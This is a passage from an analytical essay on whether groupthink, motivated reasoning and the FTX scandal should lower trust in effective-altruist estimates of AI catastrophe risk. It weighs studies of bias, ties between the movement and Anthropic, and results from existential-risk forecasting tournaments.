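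There are more innocent explanations. A commenter on *How democratic is effective altruism really* points out that readers may have disliked a critical paper because it wasn't very good. *What I learned from the criticism contest*, by a judge who read 170 entries, says that most entrants repeated familiar points, some of which critics had been making since 2011, and that many academics attacked a version of the movement that was years out of date. The judge adds that a fundamental criticism changes a reader's mind over about three years, so no panel would recognise it at the time. The same judge had long been bothered by what looked like an information cascade about AI risk, and evidently suffered no harm for saying so in public.

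Garfinkel was able to publish a list of the movement's most famous member's mistakes, and strangers could earn tens of thousands of dollars by arguing that the risk was overstated. The evidence of groupthink is therefore weaker for the movement's AI estimates than for its treatment of leaders and donors. But prizes show only that the judges valued an argument, and a group can reward dissent for years without changing its views.

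### How Janis's theory has fared

Janis held that groupthink arises when a close-knit group is under stress, is cut off from outside opinion and has a leader who makes his preferences known. Members then censor themselves, press doubters to conform and imagine that everyone agrees. He built the theory from a handful of decisions, most of which he chose because they had ended badly.

Tests have supported parts of Janis's theory of groupthink. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave small teams a crisis at a school to resolve. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions, as Janis would expect, but it made no difference whether the members were friends or strangers. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated historians' accounts of real decisions and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not. Ramon Aldag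 and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full model. Roderick Kramer later used newly released documents to re-examine the Bay of Pigs decision and concluded that Kennedy's political calculations explained it better than any wish for harmony. In 2005 Robert Baron argued that self-censorship and pressure on doubters are common even in groups that are neither close-knit nor under stress.

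So members' living together and marrying one another, which critics like to mention, is a poor reason to suspect the communities of groupthink. Isolation from outside opinion is a better one, and the field of AI safety is fairly isolated. If Baron is right, though, the same symptoms will appear in the university departments and government offices whose members think the risk is small, so finding them in the communities wouldn't show that the communities reason worse than their critics.

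### Telling a cascade from honest agreement

One test of deference is how members' estimates change after a leading source revises hers. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, from about 2050 to about 2040. Much of the evidence behind the change was already public, so members who had weighed it themselves should have moved at different times and by different amounts, some before her and some not at all. Members who had copied her should have moved by about ten years soon after she published. A researcher could check which happened using dated forum posts and forecasts.

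A researcher could also ask members, before any discussion, to write down an estimate in private along with the facts that would change it. If members had reached similar estimates independently, some would cite tests of AI systems and others the history of technology, and their estimates would not depend on any one source. In a cascade, their reasons would come from the same few people. Groupthink would show up as a difference between signed and anonymous estimates, with the anonymous ones further from the group's usual view.

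## Motivated reasoning, and which way it would push

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a certain conclusion. It could lead members to the same error even if each worked out an estimate alone, as long as the same answer suited them all. The leaders' trust in Bankman-Fried looks like an example, since several people who thought well of him were helping to spend his money. Self-interest might also distort estimates of AI risk, but it could push them down as easily as up, because people in and around the communities now have a great deal of money in AI companies.

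### Wanting to believe

Wishful thinkers and motivated reasoners, unlike liars, believe what they say. A wishful thinker believes something because she wants it to be true, while a motivated reasoner believes it because she wants to believe it. Hardly anyone wants AI to be on course to kill everybody, so wishful thinking will mostly push AI risk estimates down. But a person might still want to believe in the danger, because the belief gives her work a purpose or keeps her in agreement with her friends. Motivated reasoning can therefore push an estimate either way.

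People can't believe things at will, so a wish to reach a conclusion affects their beliefs indirectly. They look harder for evidence on one side, give it a little too much weight, or read an ambiguous result as support. They don't notice this, and they could defend their conclusion with arguments they think would convince a neutral judge. So a member's evident sincerity shows that she isn't lying, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

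### Suspiciously convenient beliefs

The philosopher Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* gives four examples. Connor, a billionaire, has become convinced that income tax is theft. Amy, a conservative Supreme Court justice, says judges should ignore their own values and apply a statute's original meaning, yet her readings of that meaning reliably support conservative rulings. Bernie, a socialist politician close to the unions, thinks the trade barriers the unions want don't hurt the world's poor, although many economists disagree. Jennifer, a religious philosopher, argues that people may keep their beliefs when able people disagree, and that how they came by those beliefs doesn't matter. Worsnip stipulates that all four are sincere and have sophisticated arguments.

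Connor holds the belief we would expect him to hold if his interests had influenced him. It would be quite a coincidence if he had weighed the arguments impartially and arrived at the view that saves him the most money, and psychologists have found motivated reasoning among people of every political outlook and level of education. So the convenience of his belief is some evidence that he holds it partly because he wants to. People who reason this way usually overrate the evidence on one side, so Connor also has some evidence that his belief goes beyond what his evidence supports. Worsnip concludes that Connor should become less confident, but not necessarily give up the belief.

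Philosophers who think the oxygen-starved pilot should trust her gauges similarly say that Connor should keep his belief if the arguments support it and drop it if they don't, however convenient it is. Eyal Tal argues that Connor may ignore the evidence of bias in either case. If his belief is rational, the evidence is misleading, and if it is irrational, he ought to give it up already and the evidence adds nothing. Worsnip replies that the evidence is useful to someone who hasn't noticed his mistake, much as a smoke alarm is useful to a sleeper whose house is already on fire. He adds that if Connor tried to follow the advice, he would re-examine his arguments, find them excellent and carry on, because the bias that shaped his first judgement would shape the second too.

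Worsnip rejects the common view that it is a fallacy to question people's motives as well as their arguments, because a motivated argument can be very hard to refute when its only fault is giving one consideration slightly too much weight.

His argument is weaker when the belief came before the financial interest. Connor's belief that tax is theft didn't make him rich, but many AI safety researchers chose the work because they already thought AI was dangerous. Their opinions would fit their salaries even without motivated reasoning. The same is true of an engineer who joined an AI company because she thought the danger was small. Before suspecting either of them of motivated reasoning, we would want to know whether the belief grew stronger once the salary began.

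### Zhang's charge from inside

Zhang made the accusation in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021) while belonging to the movement and working at one of its research organisations. Zhang quotes a consultant who had studied the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company developing it. The company paid well and never applied pressure. About ten years after the job ended, the consultant reread the paper and saw that nearly every estimate leaned slightly in the device's favour. The journal's reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable on its own.

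An AI risk estimate built up in steps is open to the same fault. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 0.6 given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.6 to the power of 6, or about 4.7%. Nudging every step up to 0.7 gives 11.8%, and nudging every step down to 0.5 gives 1.6%. None of these steps would look strange to a reviewer, yet the highest total is more than seven times the lowest. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used a six-step argument of this form to estimate a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

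Zhang thinks that motivated reasoning flourishes where people have ideological reasons to want a certain answer, seldom find out whether they were right, and rarely meet respected outsiders who disagree. Zhang thinks effective altruism has all three features. Feedback is especially poor for estimates of extinction, since nobody would be alive to check a forecast that came true.

Zhang also looked for evidence. If motivated reasoning is common, organisations' mistakes should mostly flatter them, and more careful reanalysis should usually lower their estimates of the good they do. There were several such cases:

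- Cotra followed up some of the people whose careers 80,000 Hours claimed to have changed, and some of them gave it much less credit than it had given itself.
- Giving What We Can had assumed that only 5% of its members a year would stop donating, which turned out to be optimistic.
- An outside reviewer found that the work of a charity preparing for global food disasters was less cost-effective than the charity had calculated, though still valuable.

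These cases show people overrating their own projects, which charities of every kind do. None of them is an AI risk estimate. Zhang hadn't taken a representative sample, and claimed only that the cases were consistent with widespread bias. Some replies pointed the other way. An Open Philanthropy employee reported that every investigation of an AI project had found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. Another reader recalled that the Center for Applied Rationality had dropped much of its early teaching after deciding it had little effect. A year later, Zhang accepted the criticism that the essay had treated effective altruists as a single body when a small core of people made most of the important decisions.

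### What would suit whom

Grants are the obvious reason to find high estimates convenient. Much of the movement's money goes to its own members, as Jacobin complained, and a researcher who lives on AI safety grants could lose her funding if she concluded that AI was safe. Status and a sense of purpose may matter more to her than the salary, since people with her skills could usually earn far more at an AI company. If she believes that AI may end the world, she can see her work to prevent it as one of the most important jobs there is.

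But the communities' principles also reduce the need to exaggerate. A longtermist thinks even a 1% chance of losing all future generations justifies an enormous amount of work, so she gains little by convincing herself that the chance is 20%. She has more to gain from believing that her own project helps. One member of the movement's forum admitted using cost-benefit reasoning to excuse eating more animal products, arguing that abstaining drained willpower needed for important work. The same member had seen longtermists justify whatever they already wanted to do by saying it had a small chance of improving the future.

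Staff at a safety-minded AI company such as Anthropic have a more complicated interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that the company looks great to people who think the safety problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim to people who think the problems are much harder than that. The comfortable estimate for its staff is somewhere between negligible risk and near-certain catastrophe, because the first would leave Anthropic without a special purpose and the second would mean they ought to stop building.

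| Who | What they stand to lose | Belief that would suit them | Likely push on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant-funded safety researchers | Funding, standing, purpose | The danger is great and their work reduces it | Up |
| Staff of a safety-minded AI company | Shares, salary, self-respect | The danger is real but a careful company can manage it | Towards the middle |
| Investors and executives who oppose regulation | Profits | The danger is remote | Down |
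| Commentators who have long called the danger a fantasy | Reputation | The danger is remote | Down |

### The ties to Anthropic

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. If Williams is right about the ties, they would tend to make members underrate the danger of those companies' work.

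Effective altruism has personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective-altruist conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund much of the field's research, were early investors in the company. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, has served on the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee the company.

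The sums are also large. KQED reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity, and that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. When investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, Transformer put the founders' pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly 40 times Coefficient Giving's likely spending on AI safety for the year.

This doesn't show that the movement and the company are one. The 30 conference guests are a tiny share of a company with thousands of employees, though Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". METR, a charity that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, but other groups are less strict. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large laboratories. When Transformer checked, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence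 Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from the laboratories' employees.

In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a departing member of the movement's forum accused other members of being on the AI industry's "money and glory payroll". Some readers replied that they were donating to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and one cited a survey in which only 5% of forum users wanted to speed AI up. This is decent evidence that forum users aren't enthusiastic about AI in general, but it doesn't settle much about their views on Anthropic, because a shareholder who thinks a careful company should stay at the front of the race could also say she doesn't want to speed AI up.

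Donations could bias the field even if no donor meant them to. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum post, points out that Anthropic's employees share information, friends, financial advisers and an interest in the company's success. If they fund groups that think as they do, those groups will grow and the company's harsher critics will grow more slowly. The post acknowledges that employees of drug companies often give to critics of the industry, and says that whether Anthropic's donors will behave differently can be tested. It is too early to know. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. But a rejected applicant has a motive for thinking so, and the funder may just have disliked her plans.

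### Correcting in the right direction

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, takes nearly the opposite view from Williams. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, says that effective altruism's ideas and money are the hidden force behind talk of AI safety, and that its followers want to restrict the public's access to AI. Williams thinks the same movement is too entangled with the companies to stop them. They could both be right about different people, but their views imply opposite corrections to an AI risk estimate.

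Suppose a woman puts the risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and her interests have either doubled or halved the odds she would otherwise have given. If they doubled the odds, her unbiased estimate would be about 11% (1 to 8). If they halved them, it would be about 33% (1 to 2). A listener who knows that she is biased but has no idea in which direction should average the two, which gives 22%, slightly more than she said. So the discovery that members of these communities are prone to motivated reasoning is not, by itself, a reason to think AI is safer than they claim.

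A critic who argues that the estimates should be lowered because of motivated reasoning has to show that the people who gave them had more to gain from alarm than from reassurance. That is plausible for a researcher funded by a grant, much less plausible for an Anthropic engineer who owns shares, and hard to judge for someone who has moved between the two kinds of job.

### The people who see little danger

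Worsnip's test applies equally to those who dismiss the risk. He notes that some opponents of government intervention also deny that climate change is a serious danger, which spares them from choosing between regulation they dislike and a catastrophe that only regulation could prevent. Someone who wants AI left unregulated and also thinks it harmless avoids the same choice. David Sacks is a technology investor, and Sankar's company sells AI software. Far more money depends on building AI than on warning about it. In February, Anthropic alone was worth several hundred times the year's safety grants.

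None of this shows that people who dismiss the risk are wrong. Many people who see little danger have no shares or reputation at stake, and some high estimates come from people who are equally disinterested. Asking which way their interests would push them gives no answer for these people. People at AI companies who dismiss the risk may also have joined because they already dismissed it, just as worried people went into safety research.

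Believers in AI risk and sceptics also differ in how much effort they put into their arguments. In the forum essay *Motivation gaps*, a self-described sceptic about AI catastrophe admits that much criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy. Unequal motivation would explain that. People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to spend years refining their argument, while people who think it won't usually prefer to work on something else. The case for danger will then look more thorough whether or not it is right, and an outsider comparing the two sides should allow for that.

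### Signs other than convenience

An estimate that changed when a person's interests changed would be better evidence of motivated reasoning than an estimate that merely suited those interests. Carlsmith raised his estimate of AI risk from 5% to more than 10% in 2022 while his job stayed the same. In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced his move from the main funder of AI safety to Anthropic, where he would help to design the character of its AI model, Claude. He still put the probability that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. That counts a little against motivated reasoning, but he wrote it before he had started the new job, so what he says after some years there will be more informative.

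People who speak against their own interest provide another check. Suppose AI company employees who own shares would call the danger serious 50% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it weren't. Their warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 5. If grant-funded researchers would give the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, their warning would have a ratio of only 1.5.

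In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there, and the company was about to sell shares to the public, so financial interest does not easily explain his remark, although candour about danger is also part of Anthropic's reputation.

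Coxon's case is less clear. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon left two months before his equity vested and that his fear seemed heartfelt. But Goertzel also says that Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he took the job, and that the network helped to publicise his exit. If so, an outsider should count him as another voice from the communities, not as an engineer alarmed by the work itself. Goertzel has an interest too, since he has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, mentions Anthropic's warnings to investors that AI might end the world. These are weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies selling shares list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

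The other sign of motivated reasoning is uneven scrutiny. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. The experimenters swapped the studies' methods between groups, and each side still found more fault with the study that contradicted its view. Researchers could run the same test with arguments about AI risk, using effective altruists and rationalists, AI company staff and sceptics as subjects.

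Without such an experiment, the evidence is thin and mixed. One reader of Zhang's essay noticed an urge to upvote any criticism of the movement, and wondered whether members would have been so welcoming if the same points had come from an outsider. Mowshowitz, who takes AI risk very seriously, has criticised Anthropic at length. He thought a leaked draft of its proposed AI law was not clearly better than no law. Under Zhang's test, motivated mistakes should lean one way, but the errors in the AI forecasts don't clearly do so. Yudkowsky's early predictions put disaster too early, while Cotra's first date for transformative AI was late enough that she had to bring it forward by ten years.

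The most obviously convenient beliefs are about what to do. In an interview after he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky said AI has about a 50% chance of going well if humanity stays reckless, which is not a comforting estimate. He also said that progress would slow only slightly if everyone worried about the risk left the field. He may be right, since many companies and governments want to race anyway. But a worried person would need to believe something like this to stay at an AI company with a clear conscience. He has also argued for safety measures that don't slow companies down, and Transformer reports that critics regard this as motivated reasoning. Anyone who relies on Anthropic's staff for their view of AI should therefore be more skeptical of the claim that careful companies make things better than of the claim that AI is dangerous.

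## Whether failure in one matter predicts failure in another

Critics seldom trace a particular fault, such as deference or motivated reasoning, from the scandals to the AI risk estimates. Most argue more directly that people who judged one thing badly will judge others badly too. Their argument depends on how far a fault in one matter carries over to another, which varies a great deal. A surgeon who loses her savings on shares may still operate well, but one who misreads scans at one hospital will probably misread them at the next.

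### Cowen's argument

In *A simple point about existential risk*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded, Tyler Cowen wrote that "hardly anyone associated with Future Fund" had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, though they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubted their ability to predict existential risk more generally, in systems far more complex and distant. He added that many real sources of existential risk come down to hubris and human frailty, and that he would rather invest in talented people and good institutions than in fine-tuning predictions.

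Cowen takes failure at an easy problem as a reason to doubt someone's judgment on a hard one. By the same reasoning, we would doubt a weather forecaster's prediction for next month if she couldn't tell that it was raining outside her window. But spotting the fraud at FTX wasn't so easy, since professional investors missed it too. Failure at an easy problem also predicts failure at a hard one only if both take the same ability.

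### The wounded climatologist

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, replied with a parody. In it, a journalist reports that a gunman has wounded a leading climatologist, and asks why anyone should trust the climatologist's predictions of the Earth's temperature in 2200 when he couldn't predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood.

Members of the effective-altruist forum disagreed about whether the parody was fair. One objected that it concerned a single scientist, whereas effective altruism is a movement in which some people had the job of watching for threats to it. Another, who had at first agreed with Cowen, rewrote the parody so that a hurricane injures a group of climatologists. Hurricanes are much closer to climatologists' subject than gunmen are, but the member decided that it would still be a mistake to trust their long-range climate models less, and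 no longer agreed with Cowen. The member added that if hurricanes kept injuring climatologists, people should expect less work from them, because they would evidently be bad at protecting themselves.

Other members complained that Cowen had used "existential risk" in two senses. For a fund it means closing down, and for humanity it means extinction or something about as bad. One of them added that effective altruists had overlooked the chance that FTX would collapse, rather than studied it and underestimated it, whereas they had spent years studying the risk from AI. This member thought the better lesson was that some danger to humanity might have escaped everyone's notice, as the danger to the fund did. Ord had already allowed for that in *The Precipice*, where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen man-made risks within a century at about 1 in 30. The member also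 pointed out that the Future Fund had run a public competition for project ideas, in which anyone, including Cowen, could have proposed an investigation of its donor.

But failing to ask an obvious question is also a fault of judgement, and it can make an estimate wrong as easily as bad arithmetic can. Someone might work through the steps by which AI could escape human control and never ask what governments would do after the first serious accident.

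One member weighed such failures by imagining a stranger who warns you of an outbreak of "pigeon flu" with arguments too technical to follow. You would think less of the stranger's general competence if you learned that they had made terrible forecasts of earlier epidemics, made elementary mistakes in a statistics paper, or were hopeless at video games, but the epidemic forecasts would matter most and the video games hardly at all. The member thought that missing the danger to the Future Fund was like the mistakes in statistics, and that the phrase "existential risk" had made it look like a bad epidemic forecast.

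### General competence

Cowen's defenders answered that outsiders rely on the communities' general competence, so a failure of that competence matters. One of them changed the parody again, so that a climate organisation builds its headquarters on a flood plain, buys no insurance and loses the building. Most people would then trust its assessments of climate risk somewhat less.

The same member noted that climatologists derive their authority mainly from climate science, which many people have tested against measurements. People who estimate the probability of human extinction have no comparable science to draw on, so they depend more on a reputation for thinking well about unlikely disasters. They also thought the Future Fund's work was reducing the risk to humanity, so by their own account its collapse increased that risk.

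The rejoinder seems right about why people listen to the communities. How much trust the communities should lose depends on whether their leaders had considered that billions promised by a three-year-old cryptocurrency company might not arrive. Overlooking that risk entirely would be a serious lapse, while considering it and setting the probability too low would be an ordinary mistake. The defender guessed that the leaders had recognised some risk but underestimated it, and so lowered their own opinion of the communities only moderately.

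### Too calm about FTX, too alarmed about AI

Another difficulty with the argument is that the communities' leaders weren't worried enough about FTX, whereas critics say they are too worried about AI. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a kitchen fire is likely to miss other fires, but its silence then is no reason to doubt it when it does go off. An alarm that sounds in six fires out of ten, and on one fireless night in a thousand, is more believable when it sounds than one that catches every fire but also goes off on one fireless night in fifty.

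A critic who infers from the scandals that the AI risk estimates are too high has to name a fault that could produce both scandals and inflated estimates, and only some candidate faults would.

| Possible fault | How it would explain the failure over FTX | What it would mean for AI risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting unlikely disasters | Few people seriously considered losing the money | Too low |
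| Overconfidence | Leaders were too sure of a man they knew | Too extreme, so near-certainty of doom should fall most |
| Trusting impressive people | Leaders believed Bankman-Fried | Too high or too low, depending on whom members trusted about AI |
| Carelessness | Nobody checked | Less informative, with no particular direction |
| Believing what makes one's own work important | A huge donor made ambitious plans possible | Too high among people whose work is preventing catastrophe |

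The fault that an outsider infers from the scandals can determine whether she raises or lowers her estimate of AI risk. Suppose she put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% before she heard from the communities and 10% afterwards. If she decides that they neglect unlikely disasters, and so give about half the odds they should, she should raise her estimate to about 18%. If she decides that they are careless, she might go halfway back towards her earlier view, to about 3%, since the midpoint between odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9 on a logarithmic scale is about 1 to 30.

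Cowen's explanation is hubris, which is closest to overconfidence. Overconfident people give probabilities too near 0 or 1, which could explain both MacAskill's "Very much so!" and Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. Overconfidence is a decent reason to discount Yudkowsky's estimate. It doesn't count in the same way against members who put the risk at 5%, because events that overconfident people rate at 5% tend to happen more than 5% of the time.

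### How far faults travel

Some of the best evidence that failure in one matter predicts failure in another concerns honesty. In 2015 hackers published the records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people who want affairs. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) searched the leaked records for police officers, financial advisers, executives, and people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of white-collar crimes. Officers and advisers who used the site were significantly more likely to have committed misconduct at work, and the accused were about twice as likely as others to have used it. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in corporate misconduct. An earlier version, *Do Personal Ethics Influence Corporate Ethics?* (2016), reported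 that the regional, firm and executive characteristics it examined didn't explain the link.

So private conduct does predict conduct at work, but a doubled risk can still be low. If 5% of all companies commit some kind of misconduct, then perhaps 10% of those with an unfaithful executive do. The research also compared people's private conduct with their own conduct at work, or executives' conduct with that of the companies they run. Bankman-Fried's fraud is therefore a good reason to doubt his other promises, but it is little evidence about people who never stole anything, and even an honest person can be a terrible forecaster.

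Other research suggests that faults are often tied to particular situations. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings, and found that results on different kinds of test correlated at only about 0.2. Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich reported in 2003 that students who argued one-sidedly about one public issue weren't especially likely to do so about another. If one-sided reasoning depends on the topic, then leaders who were biased toward a donor could still be fair-minded about AI, or the reverse.

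General ability carries over better from one matter to another, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But nobody has suggested that the communities' leaders vouched for Bankman-Fried because they lacked general ability.

Forecasting skill lies somewhere in between. In a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, some people were much more accurate than the rest, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The best of them, known as superforecasters, mostly kept their lead from year to year, on questions ranging from elections to wars. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, warns that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others, and that experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields.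 *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are tightly constrained. A question such as whether a country will enter recession next year has a clear answer and a deadline, but most important questions have neither.

The scandals are much weaker evidence about judgment on AI if failure in one matter only weakly predicts failure in another. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of judging its own affairs badly, and that groups that do have a 60% chance of judging AI badly too, compared with 40% for other groups. The leaders' failure to foresee the fraud, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, would raise the chance that they judge AI badly from 50% to about 50.5%. Their vouching for Bankman-Fried after the warnings, with a ratio of about 3, would raise it to 55%.

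### Screening off

People who can examine the communities' forecasts themselves have less need to infer their quality from a scandal. A conservatory that admitted a pianist because of a glowing reference would worry if it learned that the referee had been dishonest, but it would worry much less after hearing her play for an hour. Her playing screens off the reference, meaning that the indirect evidence adds nothing once the direct evidence is known.

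How far a track record screens off a scandal is usually a matter of degree. Suppose a good forecaster is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and a poor one about 60%, and you begin with even odds on which kind a forecaster is. A scandal twice as likely among poor forecasters would lower your credence that she is good from 50% to 33%. If she also got 16 of 20 past questions right, your credence should be about 76%, compared with 86% without the scandal. With 40 right out of 50, it should be about 98%, compared with 99% without the scandal.

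A forecaster's track record has to be about the question at issue to be strong evidence. Fifty good election forecasts would still leave plenty of doubt about the same person's forecast of an AI catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest direct test so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate or existential risk in general, answered questions about the short, medium and long term.

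*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the forecasting exercise. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group and let them argue before they forecast again. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 and 2030. Because nobody could be paid after an extinction for having predicted it, they also paid for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' answers.

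The median forecasts for 2100 were far apart. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI figures compare superforecasters with the AI experts only.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

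The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Few people changed their minds in four months, even though they could earn money by persuading others. One participant blamed the format of written comments, often exchanged days apart, and others remembered how much effort taking part required.

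The table only partly compares the communities with neutral judges, because many of the experts had ties to effective altruism. The organisers had advertised for participants on the effective-altruist forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective-altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the experts' higher figures are not independent support for the communities' estimates. The experts who stayed may also have been unusual. A reader of the results pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that people willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are especially open to strange ideas.

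The low figures have problems too, because people handle tiny probabilities badly. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds rather than percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected the participants less, but nobody knows how much less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the most worried participants gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other participants' AI risk forecasts would be. Both findings count against those participants. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they run less risk of an embarrassing result. People who spend their time among worried people might well come to think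 that worry is more common than it is. But the most worried participants may have expected AI to become dangerous only after the short-run questions had closed, in which case their forecasts were consistent.

### What had come true by 2025

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how much probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three are the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The fourth is the date when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

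| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected less progress than there was, but the experts came closer on every question. On average, the experts gave the actual outcome about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios together would be wrong, because a single mistake about the general pace of AI progress probably accounts for most of them.

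The experts' advantage on AI did not hold across all the resolved questions, on which they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Their better results on four AI questions are therefore weak evidence that they are especially good at judging AI.

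Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would also imply that extinction is practically impossible in any given year, and that forecast would be correct every year until extinction happened.

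The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so an outsider can't use this tournament to settle the dispute by siding with the better forecasters.

### Later forecasts of what AI would do

Other forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several tests from people on the forecasting platform Hypermind. They expected the best AI system to score about 13% on one of the tests, MATH, by the middle of 2022, and it scored about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By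 the second year machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

People who had shown good judgement in geopolitics thus did worse than people who knew AI. That counts against both the superforecasters and Cowen's inference, because if excellent judgement about wars and elections doesn't carry over to AI, poor judgement about a cryptocurrency exchange may not either.

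In the late summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Their forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar answers (*Wave 2* (2025)). On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)).

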